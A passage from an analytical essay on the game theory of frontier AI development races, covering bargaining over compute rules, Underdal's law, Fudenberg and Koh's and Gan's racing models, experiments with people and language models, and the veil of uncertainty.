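| Equalising rule | 10% | 36 | 31.5 | 22.5 | 90 |
| Proportional rule | 10% | 54 | 27 | 9 | 90 |
| Compromise | 10% | 45 | 29.25 | 15.75 | 90 |

Dasdan argues that every developer would be better off if all showed restraint than if they raced, assuming that restraint would preserve their relative positions. In that case, even a developer that is certain to win would gain. It would expect 70 without a rule and 90 with a proportional one, because it cannot enjoy the prize after a catastrophe. If restraint changes their relative positions, a shared danger may not be enough for every developer to gain. A faces the same chance of catastrophe as B and C, but still loses from the equalising rule.

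Dasdan also argues that a race wastes money on duplicated research, data centres that a better algorithm might make obsolete, and bidding wars for talent. This gives even developers that do not worry about catastrophe a reason to accept a rule. If the equalising rule saved A at least 6 in such costs, A could accept it even with the danger at 30 percent. But those savings are uncertain, and A can expect similar ones from a proportional rule that preserves its lead.

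B and C might therefore refuse the proportional rule in the hope of something better. They cannot expect the full equalising rule, because A would rather have no rule, but they can hold out for the compromise, under which A still gains 3. C is in a surprisingly strong position to do so, because if talks collapse it loses only the 2 it would have gained from the proportional rule, whereas A loses 12. A developer with little to gain from an agreement risks little by holding out for better terms. If A also refuses to give way, all three go on racing, although each would prefer either the proportional rule or the compromise to racing.

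In that case, the developers had two good rules and could not choose between them. Applying his test, Wicksell would wrongly take their failure to agree as proof that no rule was worth having.

Hovi and Sprinz show in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* that when everyone prefers either of two proposals to the status quo, the outcome can depend on which is voted on first. If the developers vote on the compromise first, A vetoes it, knowing that B and C will accept the proportional rule rather than get nothing. If they vote on the proportional rule first, B or C vetoes it, and A then settles for the compromise. The order alone changes A's payoff by 9. This works only if everyone believes that the second vote is the last, because a developer that expects a third may veto both proposals.

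### The law of the least ambitious programme

The political scientist Arild Underdal studied international fisheries, where countries must agree on limits that none can impose on the others. He concluded that when a rule needs the agreement of all the significant parties, they will get only what is "acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". Hovi and Sprinz call this the law of the least ambitious program. It assumes that the parties decide unanimously, act rationally and care only about their own payoffs. The assumption of unanimity is often realistic. According to figures that Hovi and Sprinz cite, 79 percent of the decision rules that members of international environmental agreements use in practice require unanimity or consensus.

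The law works well in the example if the only question is how strict a compute cap should be. Suppose that a looser cap cuts the chance of catastrophe to 15 percent and gives A, B and C odds of 50, 32.5 and 17.5 percent. A then expects 42.5, slightly more than its baseline, so it accepts this cap, although it would veto the full one. B and C would both prefer the full cap, but they have to accept what A will sign. The least willing party has set the level, which leaves the chance of catastrophe 5 points higher than under the full cap.

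The proportional rule changes the result because it cuts the danger to 10 percent, as the full cap does, and A prefers it to every other option. A objected only to losing its lead. Developers bargain over both how safe the race will be and who is likely to win it, whereas Underdal's law ranks options only by how ambitious they are. A proposal that fails because of its effect on the lead may therefore succeed in a different form that is just as safe.

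The smallest developer, rather than the leader, can be the least willing to agree. The proportional rule raises each developer's payoff by the same fraction, so the smallest developer gains least in absolute terms. If audits and paperwork reduce every developer's payoff by 3, A still gains 9 overall and B gains 3, but C loses 1 and vetoes the rule.

Weak rules can still be worth having, though they may achieve far less than is possible. In Gan's model of competing labs, the chance of catastrophe is 75.0 percent if they race. Requiring every lab to spend at least a quarter of its compute on safety reduces it to 53.6 percent, while the research share that maximizes the labs' joint payoff reduces it to 4.1 percent. If the labs could agree only on the safety requirement, they would get less than a third of the larger reduction.

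### Getting past the least willing party

Underdal's law applies to a rule that the parties consider "only on its own merits". They can also combine several rules into a package, so that a party that loses on one rule gains on another. A might accept a rule that narrows its research lead if the same agreement let it sell its newest model without a long wait. B and C might accept a proportional limit on research if A promised to keep its older models available to them as research tools. Packages work best when each side gives up something it values less than the other side does.

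They also give a hold-out more to ask for. Hanken notes that Hungary blocked European Union sanctions against Russia and delayed aid to Ukraine to put pressure on the EU in unrelated disputes over funding and the rule of law. But a hold-out can ask for too much. The EU also needed unanimity in the 1980s to limit pollution from large power plants, and Britain was the least willing member. Hovi and Sprinz recount that other members compensated the countries that had sided with Britain, and that Britain gave way once it was alone.

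An agreement can also give its members different duties. In the example where audits cost each developer 3, C vetoes a rule that would add 20 to the total because C cannot recover its own costs. Suppose the developers instead divide the same total cost of 9 so that A bears 5, B 3 and C 1. A then gains 7, B gains 3 and C gains 1, so all three can sign. The chance of catastrophe is still 10 percent as long as C's lighter duties do not let it do anything dangerous. This is more plausible for paperwork than for limits on research, since C could use a looser research limit to catch up with the leaders.

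How long a rule lasts also determines who can end it. Hovi and Sprinz point out that any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have blocked the sanctions that the Council imposed on Iraq in 1990. But once the sanctions were in force, lifting them required a new vote, which any permanent member could veto. In the same way, if a rule for developers continues until all of them agree to end it, the developer that likes it most can preserve it, whereas the least willing developer can end a rule that expires every year unless all of them renew it. A hesitant leader that can't simply leave the agreement will prefer an expiry date, and offering one may be the smallest concession that gets it to sign.

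Finally, the others can go ahead without the least willing party. Underdal later added that only "pivotal" parties, those an agreement cannot do without, have a real veto. Hovi and Sprinz cite the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which came into force although the United States had rejected it. Whether a developer is pivotal depends on how much of the danger it creates and how far it would get ahead of the others by staying out.

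Suppose that B and C slow down without A. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 25 percent, and A's chance of winning rises to 70 percent, with 22 for B and 8 for C. B then expects 16.5 and C expects 6, less than with no agreement, so they need A to join. Now suppose that A and B slow down without C. If the chance of catastrophe falls to 12 percent and the chances of winning become 58, 29 and 13 percent, A expects 51.0 and B expects 25.5. Both are well above their baselines, so A and B gain even if C refuses. But C now expects 11.4, more than the 9 it would get by joining them under the proportional rule. B may see this and decide to stay out too, which would leave A slowing down alone.

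## When a shared risk of catastrophe makes restraint pay

A developer may have a reason to hold back even if nobody signs a rule, because a catastrophe would end its own profits along with everyone else's. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed that this would be "better for the world", but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why coordination should be so hard when both men want it. Part of the answer depends on how large the danger is compared with the profit from going faster.

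### Two developers and a safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh imagine two developers that each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A developer's capability is the sum of its past progress, so racing for two units of time adds two units of capability. A safety threshold represents the level of capability that safety research and public institutions can cope with. It rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, that the developers cannot change.

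The danger depends only on the leader, the more capable of the two developers. There is no risk until the leader passes the threshold. After that, both developers face a hazard, meaning a chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends the profits of both. The hazard may rise as the leader gets further above the threshold. It continues during a pause, because the dangerous model still exists, and stops only when safety has caught up.

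Until a disaster happens, developer i earns profit at the rate

exp(αA_i − βA_j)

where A_i is its own capability and A_j is its rival's. The number α measures how quickly a developer's own progress raises its profit, and β how quickly its rival's progress lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both earn more when both advance equally. Development itself costs nothing, and the developers discount future profits at a rate r.

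If both developers start at the threshold, they can pace, which means advancing at speed g so that they stay exactly at the threshold. They then face no risk. If both race instead, each gains an extra 1 − g of capability per unit of time, and each one's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If only one speeds up, its profit grows faster by a larger amount, (1 − g)α, because its rival makes no extra progress that would reduce it.

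These two growth rates are the cutoffs in the main result. Fudenberg and Koh compare them with the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth as much as the actual race, where the hazard can rise. The last column of the table uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | Equilibria | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
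| Between the cutoffs | Racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | Above 1.0 |

Suppose the hazard is 0.9 and r is 3. For each unit of current profit, pacing forever is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40 to each developer and racing forever is worth 1/(3 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.345, so both would rather pace. If one speeds up, the other sees it at once and races too, so the first gets 0.345 instead of 0.40. But if both are already racing, neither gains by slowing down alone, because the hazard it would avoid (0.9) is less than the profit growth it would give up (1.0).

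This resembles the stag hunt. Below 0.5, both developers prefer racing to pacing, which makes the game Deadlock. The prisoner's dilemma does not appear at any level of danger, because a developer that cheats has no time to profit before its rival responds.

The cutoffs are easier to judge as yearly rates. Suppose that racing instead of pacing would add 20 percent a year to a developer's profit growth if its rival's speed stayed the same, but only 5 percent if the rival also raced. Pacing is possible when the yearly chance of catastrophe is above 5 percent, and racing stops being an equilibrium when it is above 20 percent. In a fast-growing industry, the upper cutoff could be very high. If racing alone would double a developer's profits every year compared with pacing, the yearly chance of catastrophe would have to exceed 50 percent before the developer would slow down while its rival kept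 racing.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, since a developer that paces gives up less speed. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers them to 0.2 and 0.4, and at a hazard of 0.9 pacing is then the only equilibrium. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises with the distance above the threshold, faster safety research also makes racing less dangerous, so racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the developers can.

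### When a leader lets its rival catch up

A leader that slows down gives away part of its lead, so it needs a reason to expect something in return. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader is at the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20, and the follower's capability is 0.10. The leader paces at speed 0.5 while the follower races at speed 1, so the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. Until then, the follower is below the threshold and adds no danger. Once it has caught up, the follower gains more from pacing alongside the leader than from starting a race.

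With the same α, β, g and r, and an effective hazard of 0.9, this is worth 0.370 to the leader per unit of its initial profit, against 0.345 for racing from the start. If the follower kept racing after drawing level, the leader would get only 0.340. The leader's decision therefore depends on what it expects the follower to do at that point, and a small change in confidence could reverse it. This gives the follower a reason to promise restraint, but the promise is believable only if pacing will still be in the follower's interest once it has drawn level.

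The leader will not wait if its lead is too valuable. For a constant hazard of 0.9, the formulas imply that a leader on the threshold should race if it is more than about 0.29 ahead, because it would lose too much profit while the follower caught up. The leader will also not wait if safety is too far behind. In this example, two equally capable developers would pause for safety to catch up only if they were no more than about 0.06 above the threshold. Both would prefer to pace at the start, but after racing for 0.12 units of time they would pass that point and prefer to keep racing, so an agreement that comes slightly late may no longer offer them anything.

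### Progress that rivals cannot see

Developers have unreleased models, so rivals may find out late that a developer has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag of length L between building a capability and deploying it. Rivals see the capability only when the developer deploys it, which is also when it starts to earn profit and create risk.

A developer can now promise to pace and secretly race for L units of time, which gives it a lead of (1 − g)L by the time its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but no faster than the cheat, so it never closes the gap. Cheating is worthwhile if L is longer than a critical length, L*. In the running example with a constant hazard of 0.9, L* is about 0.61. At a lag of 1, secret racing is worth 0.410 and pacing 0.40. A long enough lag therefore brings back the prisoner's dilemma, because both developers would still gain from a pact to pace but each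 would break it.

The lag matters only at intermediate levels of danger. Below the lower cutoff, no equilibrium supports pacing even if the lag is very short, and above the upper cutoff, pacing can be sustained whatever the lag. Between the two cutoffs, developers could make a pact hold by showing their unreleased progress to an outsider. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, who work inside the company but are staff of an independent testing organisation such as METR.

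We cannot use the example to judge whether the real delay between training and release is too long, because its time unit is arbitrary and only the ratios between the rates matter. If the developers discount future profits at 10 percent a year, one unit is 30 years and L* is about 18 years, far longer than any real delay. If they discount at 100 percent a year because they expect the race to be over soon, L* is 22 months.

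### Why three developers race so fast

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models developers that cannot respond to each other. Three equal developers each choose what share of compute to devote to capability research, and keep that share fixed from the automation of software engineering until AI outperforms top human experts. If there is no catastrophe, every developer keeps its business, and one also wins a prize worth three times as much as that business. Reaching that level of AI a year before a rival multiplies a developer's odds of winning against that rival by 2.5.

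Suppose one of three developers considers arriving a month later. Discounting reduces its expected payoff by 0.25 percent, and the fall in its chance of winning from 33.3 to 31.7 percent reduces it by another 2.5 percent. The delay also makes a catastrophe less likely, but because the developer creates only a third of the danger, delaying alone removes only a third of the hazard that a delay by all three would remove. The delay is worthwhile only if that third exceeds 2.75 percent, which means a month's delay by all three would have to remove about 8.3 percent.

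Gan calls this figure the racing hurdle, and the general formula is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival helps, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. With N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle has these parts:

- 0.25 percent a month for discounting, which developers would bear under a common rule too;
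- 0.50 percent because each developer's delay removes only its own share of the hazard;
- 7.5 percent for the contest, since a developer that delays alone becomes less likely to win.

If all three developers must put the same share of their compute into research, they slow down together and their chances of winning don't change, so the hurdle falls to 0.25 percent and they accept far more delay. When they race, they put 50 percent of their compute into research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The best common share for them jointly is 0.06 percent, at which they finish in 69 months with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. This nearly halts capability research, and capabilities still advance mainly because compute doubles every six months. If the rule can delay them by at most a year, the best share is 7.7 percent and the chance of catastrophe is 47 percent.

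The hurdle rises with the number of developers, because each has more rivals to take the prize from and creates a smaller part of the danger. The hurdle is 5.0 percent for two developers, 8.3 percent for three and 10.6 percent for four. Going from two developers to four raises research from 11 percent of compute to 95 percent, the most the model allows, and raises the chance of catastrophe from 53 to 81 percent. Here Gan assumes that the total danger at a given research share is the same however many developers there are. If each newcomer adds its own danger instead, developers may not race harder as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one developer to five.

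All these figures describe a scenario partly based on the AI Futures Project's worked example, and are not estimates of what real companies would do. Gan assumes that racing developers use half their compute for research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. The 7.5 percent is therefore not evidence that the contest is the main reason companies race. If an early arrival helped half as much, the developers would use 8 percent of their compute for research, finish in 29 months and face a 49 percent chance of catastrophe.

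### One developer's restraint and a rule for all

If one developer goes down to 0.06 percent by itself, the other two reduce their research from 50 percent of compute to 35, since they have one serious rival fewer. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule achieves. (Gan notes that with a smaller prize, the rivals might speed up instead.)

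Gan's payoff formula also gives each developer's expected payoff. The table sets the value of a surviving business at 100 and the prize at 300. A developer that restrains itself uses 0.06 percent of its compute for research. A developer that races uses 50 percent, or 35 percent when one rival restrains itself.

| | Each developer that restrains expects | Each developer that races expects |
|---|---|---|
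| All three race | – | 48 |
| One restrains | 38 | 101 |
| Two restrain | 54 | 224 |
| All three restrain | 158 | – |

A developer that restrains itself alone loses about a fifth of its expected payoff and doubles that of its rivals. A common rule more than triples every developer's payoff, so none loses overall by agreeing to it, although all give up years of progress. But while the others follow the rule, any one developer can raise its payoff from 158 to 224 by going back to racing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the developers need some way to detect and punish breaches.

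Gan's model produces a different game from Fudenberg and Koh's mainly because of what developers can do after they see a rival speed up. In Gan's model they can do nothing, while in Fudenberg and Koh's basic model they respond at once. Real companies are somewhere in between, because they can move chips from one use to another quickly but may not know for months that a rival has done so. Faster detection would bring them closer to the stag hunt, where a pact depends more on confidence that others will comply than on penalties.

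The benefit of a common rule also depends heavily on the level of danger. When Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the best common rule cuts that chance to 3.8 percent but raises each developer's payoff by only about a fifth, instead of tripling it. That gain could easily disappear if the rule also narrowed the developer's lead or cost it a year of revenue, losses that Gan's payoffs leave out.

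Requiring more safety work reduces the risk less than a speed rule does, because developers respond by going faster. When every developer in Gan's model must use a quarter of its compute for safety, all of them put the other three quarters into research and leave none for serving customers. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and developers kept their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66 percent. For the same reason, Gan expects that the White House accord can lower the risk but will not slow the race.

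In theory, developers would slow their research if they all published all their capability findings immediately. Nobody could get ahead, and each would have to weigh the full danger that its research created. Gan finds that they would slow to the same pace as under the common rule, without any limit on research. But even a short delay before publication would bring back part of the contest, as would any research that developers kept secret. Foreign rivals could also use the findings. The leader, which has the most valuable secrets, might resist full publication more than a limit on compute.

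### A frontrunner and a laggard

The developers in Gan's model are equals, and in Fudenberg and Koh's a follower can always catch up with a leader that waits. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states with a lasting difference in strength, a frontrunner and a laggard. Each decides once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A winner that has raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both states. There are four possible outcomes.

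| Outcome | Frontrunner | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses |
| Trust | Pauses if it expects the laggard to | Pauses if it expects the frontrunner to |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races |
| Preemption | Races | Races |

The outcome depends mostly on C, which measures how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the value of winning safely. In the paper's "informed enemies" case, the winner takes everything and the stronger side usually wins. If the two states are equally strong, the paper's formulas give Preemption when C is below about 1.6, Trust between 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony above that. C has to be so high before a state will pause whatever its rival does because a state that races while an equally strong rival pauses wins 82 percent of the time.

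Suppose the frontrunner would win 90 percent of the time if both made the same choice. At a C of 2, where equal states would be in the Trust outcome, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. The frontrunner is so likely to win anyway that racing would mostly add danger, but the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent by racing. When C is above about 3.7, the laggard pauses too. A wide gap can therefore make a pause easier or harder to reach, depending on how much the weaker side fears a catastrophe.

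The results would be less hopeful for companies that cared only about profit. Such a company gets nothing after a catastrophe or after losing a winner-take-all race, so the two outcomes are equally bad for it. C is therefore zero, and the company races. With C at zero, the formulas imply that it would pause alongside an equal rival only if the loser could still expect at least 61 percent of what the winner gets. States have much more to lose, including their populations, so a moratorium that suits two governments may not suit the companies they govern.

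### How people and language models play

Researchers cannot easily test these predictions on frontier developers, but they have observed other people in experimental races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports on about 340 people who played the game with Deadlock payoffs in pairs. In every round, they chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and had a larger immediate payoff. However, the winner could lose everything, and the probability of this rose with the winner's share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

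Two players who always played unsafe could expect 27 each when the maximum risk was 60 percent and 7 each when it was 90 percent, well below the 59 each for two safe players. People still often chose the unsafe option, and the planned comparison found no significant difference in how often they did so between the two risk levels. People's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In unplanned analyses, people were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so and when they were falling behind.

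This suggests that people respond more to their rival than to the size of the danger, which would make early restraint by one side more valuable than the models imply. But in the experiment, a setback could hit only a winner who had taken risks. The loser never suffered from either player's unsafe choices, so the players did not face the shared risk that makes restraint worthwhile in the three models.

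*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on the same game. In the first five rounds, the human players had played unsafe 56 percent of the time, while the models' rates ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 played unsafe 33 percent of the time. Adding more competitors had no consistent effect. In a separate check, a small model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. A model can therefore make choices that look strategic without being able to work out what happens next in the game, and the results are weak evidence of how companies behave.

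### When developers disagree about the danger

All three formal models assume that the players agree on how dangerous the race is. Frontier developers do not, and one developer that doubts the danger can be enough to start a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, suppose that A thinks the hazard is 0.9 and B thinks it is 0.4. B prefers racing whatever A does, since 0.4 is below the lower cutoff. A would like both to pace, but 0.9 is below the upper cutoff, so A does better by racing if B races. The more optimistic developer decides the outcome, much as the least willing party does in Underdal's law.

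Evidence about the danger could therefore help an agreement more than a better-designed rule would, but only if it convinces the optimists. The developers that already worry most are easier to persuade, but persuading them is less useful. Raising A's estimate from 0.9 to 0.95 changes nothing, while raising B's from 0.4 to 0.6 makes pacing possible.

Two developers may both be willing to stop and still race, because neither knows that the other is willing. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model developers that each suspect the other will never stop, whatever the danger. They also assume that a developer that stops cannot start again. When trust is low, the developers race until disaster in every equilibrium, even if both are willing to stop. When trust is moderate, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. Two willing developers become very unlikely to race forever only when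 trust is high.

Better monitoring does not always help. If each developer can quickly see whether the other has stopped, waiting for the other to stop first becomes less risky. At a middling level of trust, faster detection can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop at once, and detection must become faster still to restore it. A rule that set a date for everyone to stop would remove the temptation to wait, provided that each developer believed the others would comply.

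### Motives other than profit

In both company models, developers fear a catastrophe only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if developers also counted the harm to everyone else. Gan's best common rule leaves out that harm too, so a rule designed for the public might require even slower development. If the heads of these companies mean what they say about the risks, the models probably underestimate how much restraint they would accept.

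Concern for other people can also make a developer race. In both company models, the danger is the same whichever developer leads, but real developers often think they are safer than their rivals. Suppose A believes that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if it wins and 30 percent if B wins. If A has a 60 percent chance of winning, it estimates the total risk at 18 percent. A rule that cuts A's chance of winning to 40 percent raises that estimate to 22 percent, unless the rule also makes development safer. If A means well, it would vote against the rule. If B also thinks it is the safer developer, both will resist any rule that might help the other, and each will believe it is acting responsibly.

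Such a developer should find a proportional rule easier to accept, because the rule slows the race without making the supposedly reckless rival more likely to win. It should also accept a rule that makes the rival safer, such as a common safety standard. A developer that refuses both probably has other reasons for wanting to race.

### More than two or three developers

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two companies, but their main argument extends to any number of developers if each sees immediately when another stops. Each developer stops because it expects the others to see this and follow, until only one is left, and it no longer gains by continuing. This requires every developer to be confident that the others will reason the same way. The argument fails if one developer is slow to notice that another has stopped, or thinks the danger is exaggerated.

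Some older work suggests that the pattern of competition matters as well as the number of competitors. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022) simulated populations of 100 or more developers that could follow or ignore safety precautions. When every developer competed with every other, unsafe development often spread even though safe development would have been better for all of them. It spread much less when a few developers had many connections and most had few. The highly connected developers influenced the rest, so a regulator could concentrate on them. This result is only loosely relevant to five or six frontier developers that all compete with one another. The simulations also assumed that a disaster would harm only the developers that had taken the risk.

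A pact also does not need to include every company that trains AI models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a developer below the safety threshold adds no danger, so the leaders can pace safely without a smaller rival until it reaches that threshold. If the leaders pace at speed 0.5 and an outsider 0.2 behind them races at full speed, they have 0.4 units of time to bring it into the agreement before it reaches the threshold and can push the frontier beyond it. The same limit applies between countries. Gan finds that a pact can last only while monitoring stays affordable and a cheat would need longer to catch up than the other side needs to respond.

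## Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

The developer in front usually has the most to lose from an agreement. In the example of three developers racing for a prize worth 100, A vetoes the equalising rule because it knows it is ahead. If the three had negotiated before they knew who would lead, A might have signed.

### Two veils

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents or social position. He used this to work out what would be fair, since people who don't know their own position cannot favour it. They cannot estimate their chances either, so they make the worst position as good as possible. By this test, the equalising rule is best for the three developers, because the one in last place expects 22.5 under it, compared with 9 under the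 proportional rule and 7 without a rule. That may be a good argument that A ought to sign, but it gives A no selfish reason to do so, because A already knows its position.

In *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock describe people choosing a constitution who know who they are but really cannot foresee which future votes they will lose. Even selfish people in that position want rules that treat the losers tolerably. According to Finus and Pintassilgo's *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (2010), Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan named this condition the "veil of uncertainty" in 1985, and the political scientist Oran Young applied the idea to agreements between states in 1994. Young argued that states agree more easily when they do not know how an agreement will divide the gains and costs among them.

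For frontier developers, the argument has three premises:

1. When the developers negotiate, none of them knows what position it will hold while the rule applies.
2. The rule will last long enough for those later positions to matter more than today's.
3. Each developer signs if it expects to do at least as well with the rule as without it.

So all of them may agree to a rule before they know who will lead, even though the one that ends up leading would then veto it. The third premise is also the first premise of the argument that developers never all agree to a rule that matters. The veil is compatible with that premise, but it avoids the second, that any rule that matters costs some developer, because when they sign, no developer expects to be the one that loses, although one eventually does.

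### How sure of leading is too sure?

Suppose that the developers sign before they know who will lead, and that the leader, the runner-up and the third developer then have the payoffs that A, B and C had before. The leader expects 42 without the equalising rule and 36 with it. The other two average 14 without it and 27 with it. If a developer gives itself a probability q of leading, and is otherwise equally likely to come second or third, it expects

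42q + 14(1 − q) = 14 + 28q without the rule

36q + 27(1 − q) = 27 + 9q with the rule

A developer signs if 19q is no more than 13, where q is its chance of leading, so q can be as high as 13/19, or about 68 percent. If it has a one-in-three chance of each position, the rule raises its expected payoff from 23.3 to 30. A developer that puts its chance of leading at 60 percent still gains 1.6 in expectation.

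Because only one developer can lead, the developers' estimates of their own chances of leading add up to 100 percent if they are consistent with one another. At most one estimate can then exceed 68 percent, so at most one developer objects. The exact limit depends on where a developer expects to finish if it doesn't lead. It is 64 percent for a developer that would certainly come second and 72 percent for one that would certainly come third. Both limits are above one half, so there is still at most one objector, but if the decision must be unanimous, one objector can block the rule.

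Overconfident developers can all object to the same rule. If each of the three thinks it has a 70 percent chance of leading, each expects 33.6 without the rule and 33.3 with it, so all three refuse. Their estimates add up to 210 percent, so at least two of them must be badly wrong, and by refusing they give up a rule that would have added 20 to their combined total. Companies that have raised money on the promise of winning may well be this overconfident.

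Not knowing who will lead also makes it easier to choose between good rules. When A, B and C knew their positions, A preferred the proportional rule to the equalising one by 18, and the three could end up with neither. A developer with a one-in-three chance of each position expects 30 under either rule, so it has no reason to prefer one. With a 40 percent chance of leading, it prefers the proportional rule by only 1.8. Risk aversion would make both rules more attractive than no rule, and the equalising rule more attractive still, because it leaves the smallest gap between winning and losing positions.

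But whoever turns out to lead can gain 6 by ending the equalising rule. An agreement that relies on developers not knowing who will lead therefore has to be hard to leave, through either a penalty of more than 6 or a law that no longer depends on the leader's consent.

### How long a lead lasts

The veil of uncertainty depends on how hard it is for developers to predict who will lead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index of what models can do. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days from March 2023. Another 17 models took the lead between then and June 2026, each for less than 100 days, and the median lead was about seven weeks. If a rule is meant to last for years, the developer of today's best model can hardly count on still having the best one when the rule matters most.

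However, a company can keep the lead by replacing its own model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI's o1 overtook it and led for another 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months. According to the scores in Epoch's table, OpenAI had the top model for all but 23 days of the year from 10 June 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro led for those 23 days. If OpenAI had used that year to estimate its chance of leading, it would have arrived at 94 percent and vetoed the equalising rule.

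That would have been too confident, since some of its leads were tiny. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that score 155.9 and 155.6 on the index. In June, the news site ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, but Epoch's later table puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3. Epoch revises old scores as it adds benchmarks and models, and its uncertainty range for each of these two models is more than 10 points wide, so it is hard to say who led even in hindsight.

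Other advantages are easier to predict. A developer that has signed contracts for chips and data centres years ahead knows roughly how much compute it will own, and Google and Meta can expect to keep earning money from their other businesses. Developers can therefore foresee who would lose most from a compute cap more easily than who would lose most from a risk ceiling, so some that would refuse the cap might accept the ceiling.

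Open-weight publishers can also predict fairly well how a rule would affect them. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A company that publishes its weights can therefore be fairly sure that it will not lead while it keeps doing so, and it knows how a ban on publishing them would affect it.

Close competition makes it hard to predict who will lead, which should make developers more willing to sign an agreement. However, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* finds that the temptation to race is greatest when the two states are nearly level, so uncertainty about who will lead may be greatest when an agreement is hardest to keep. But the paper also finds that a pause is rational under a wider range of conditions when there is more uncertainty about the capability needed to build superintelligence, because neither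 state can be certain that a sprint would win.

### When uncertainty blocks a reform

Economists have also found that uncertainty about who will win and lose can be an obstacle to reform. In *Resistance to Reform*, Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) ask why governments so often fail to adopt policies that would make their countries richer. In one example, a trade reform would make 60 percent of people better off by 0.2 each and 40 percent worse off by the same amount. Of 100 voters, 40 already work in the industry that will grow, so they know they will gain. The other 60 know that 20 of them will gain and 40 will lose, but not which ones. Each of the 60 therefore expects to lose about 0.07 and votes against the reform. It fails by 60 votes to 40, although 60 people would have gained from it.

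Uncertainty can also lead a majority to pass a reform that most of them later regret. But Fernandez and Rodrik point out that this mistake is easier to correct than rejecting a good reform. After people adopt a bad reform, they discover who has lost and can repeal it, but if they reject a good one, they learn nothing that would change their minds, so uncertainty favours the status quo overall. As evidence, Fernandez and Rodrik cite Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where authoritarian governments opened up trade against the wishes of business, and business then became the firmest defender of the new policy.

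The same thing could happen to developers that decide by majority. Suppose that under a harsh rule the leader loses 25, the runner-up gains 10 and the third developer gains 20. If everyone knows their positions, the second and third developers outvote the leader and the rule passes. If instead A and B are equally likely to lead and C is certain to come third, A and B each expect to lose 7.5, so they outvote C and the rule fails. Uncertainty blocks the rule in this case because only A and B are unsure of their positions, while the largest gain goes to C, which already knows it will come third.

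Fernandez and Rodrik's result depends on majority voting or a similar procedure based on the number of supporters. If every developer has a veto and they all know their positions, a rule can pass only if it makes nobody worse off in any position. Developers that don't yet know their positions can't expect to lose from such a rule either. Not knowing who will lead can therefore make unanimous agreement possible but cannot prevent it, provided that developers estimate their chances correctly and care only about average outcomes. In a legislature that decides by majority, the same uncertainty can also prevent agreement.

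People can also adapt to a reform they would have rejected. *Resistance to Reform* (2004), a published comment on Fernandez and Rodrik's paper of the same name, argues that a reform draws people into the activities that benefit from it, and those who have moved will then vote to keep it. A developer that had reorganised itself under a research limit, perhaps by moving its best people to work on safety or on cheaper ways to serve customers, would likewise lose something if the limit ended. This would make the leader less eager to leave, but might not fully offset what it would lose by staying.

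### Not knowing who benefits or who pays

Environmental agreements are a closer comparison because countries, like developers, join voluntarily and can benefit from others' restraint without joining. In *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, Na and Shin (1998) compare talks held before and after three countries learn how much each would gain from lower pollution. All three join if they negotiate before learning this. If they learn first, at least one always stays out, because countries that would gain different amounts no longer want the same agreement. Na and Shin conclude that better scientific information may do harm. According to Finus and Pintassilgo, Helm (1998) and Kolstad (2005) illustrate the same idea with two players.

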